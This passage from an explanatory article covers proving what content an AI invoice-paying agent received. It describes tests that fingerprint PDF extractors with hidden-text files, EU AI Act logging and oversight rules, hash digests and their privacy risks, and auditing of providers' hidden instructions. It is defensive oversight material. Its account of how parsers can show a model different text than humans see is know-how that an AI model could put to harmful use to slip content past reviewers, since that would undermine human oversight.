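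They also tested seven PDF extractors available through LangChain, a common toolkit for building AI applications. Two files were enough to separate all seven, according to the paper, though the shortened outputs it prints are identical for two of them. These are some of the results:

| Extractor | Page showing "LARK-27" | Page showing "ABC" |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | Names of the letter shapes |
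| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |

These tests used known extractors, whose output the researchers could read directly. A commercial service may clean up the text, run OCR when extraction fails, or use a modified version of a library. Liu and Ming therefore treat a result from a live service as evidence of a parser family or a kind of behaviour, and do not claim to identify the exact program.

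The clerk's company may not need to know the program's name if it sends the same test files every week and investigates when the answers change. The files should go through the same product as the invoices, and some should be as long as the company's longest documents, since Gemini's web chat behaved differently at 120 pages. These tests would still not prove what the model received from any particular invoice.

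### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems they don't have to include a copy or digest of the model input. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must include the input data that led to a match and identify the people who verified the result.

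Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article does not explicitly require them to see the same content as the model. A company could meet the wording of the requirements on logs and oversight and still be unable to show what its model received.

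The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can check the amended text before relying on the original date.

### Privacy, repeatability and secrecy

A digest can confirm a guess about a document even though it does not contain the document. Suppose someone has the digest of an invoice, has the supplier's standard invoice form, and knows everything except the total, which is below $10,000. An ordinary computer can quickly try all of the roughly one million possible amounts in cents. Adding a secret random value to the document before computing the digest prevents this.

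Deleting records for privacy also limits what an investigation can recover. If the company deletes the invoice after a few years and keeps only the digest and the secret value, an investigator can check whether someone else's copy is genuine but cannot reconstruct a lost one. Keeping every page image and token list would solve this, but the company would have to store much more personal and commercial information.

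Digests match only when the data is exactly the same, so harmless technical differences can cause a mismatch. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's toolkit for approving agent actions wrote decimal numbers in a format specific to Python. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced different digests in a checker written in another language. The toolkit would then have rejected a valid approval, which is safer than accepting a false one but still interrupts work.

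Images have the same problem, because resizing libraries round differently. The company can reduce mismatches by using the same software versions each time and computing the digest from whole-number pixel values. If a language model performs the OCR, its text may vary between runs, so the company should convert the invoice once and keep the result. Randomness in the main model's answers does not affect the proof, which covers only the input.

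Providers also have reasons to keep their standing instructions and filters secret, since these may be commercially valuable and publishing them could help people evade safeguards. A provider could include a digest of its hidden instructions in each receipt, so that customers would know when the instructions had changed but couldn't read them. An independent auditor could read the text in confidence and publish its digest for customers to compare with their receipts. The clerk's company could then verify that its invoice arrived intact, but would have to rely on the auditor's judgement about the hidden instructions.
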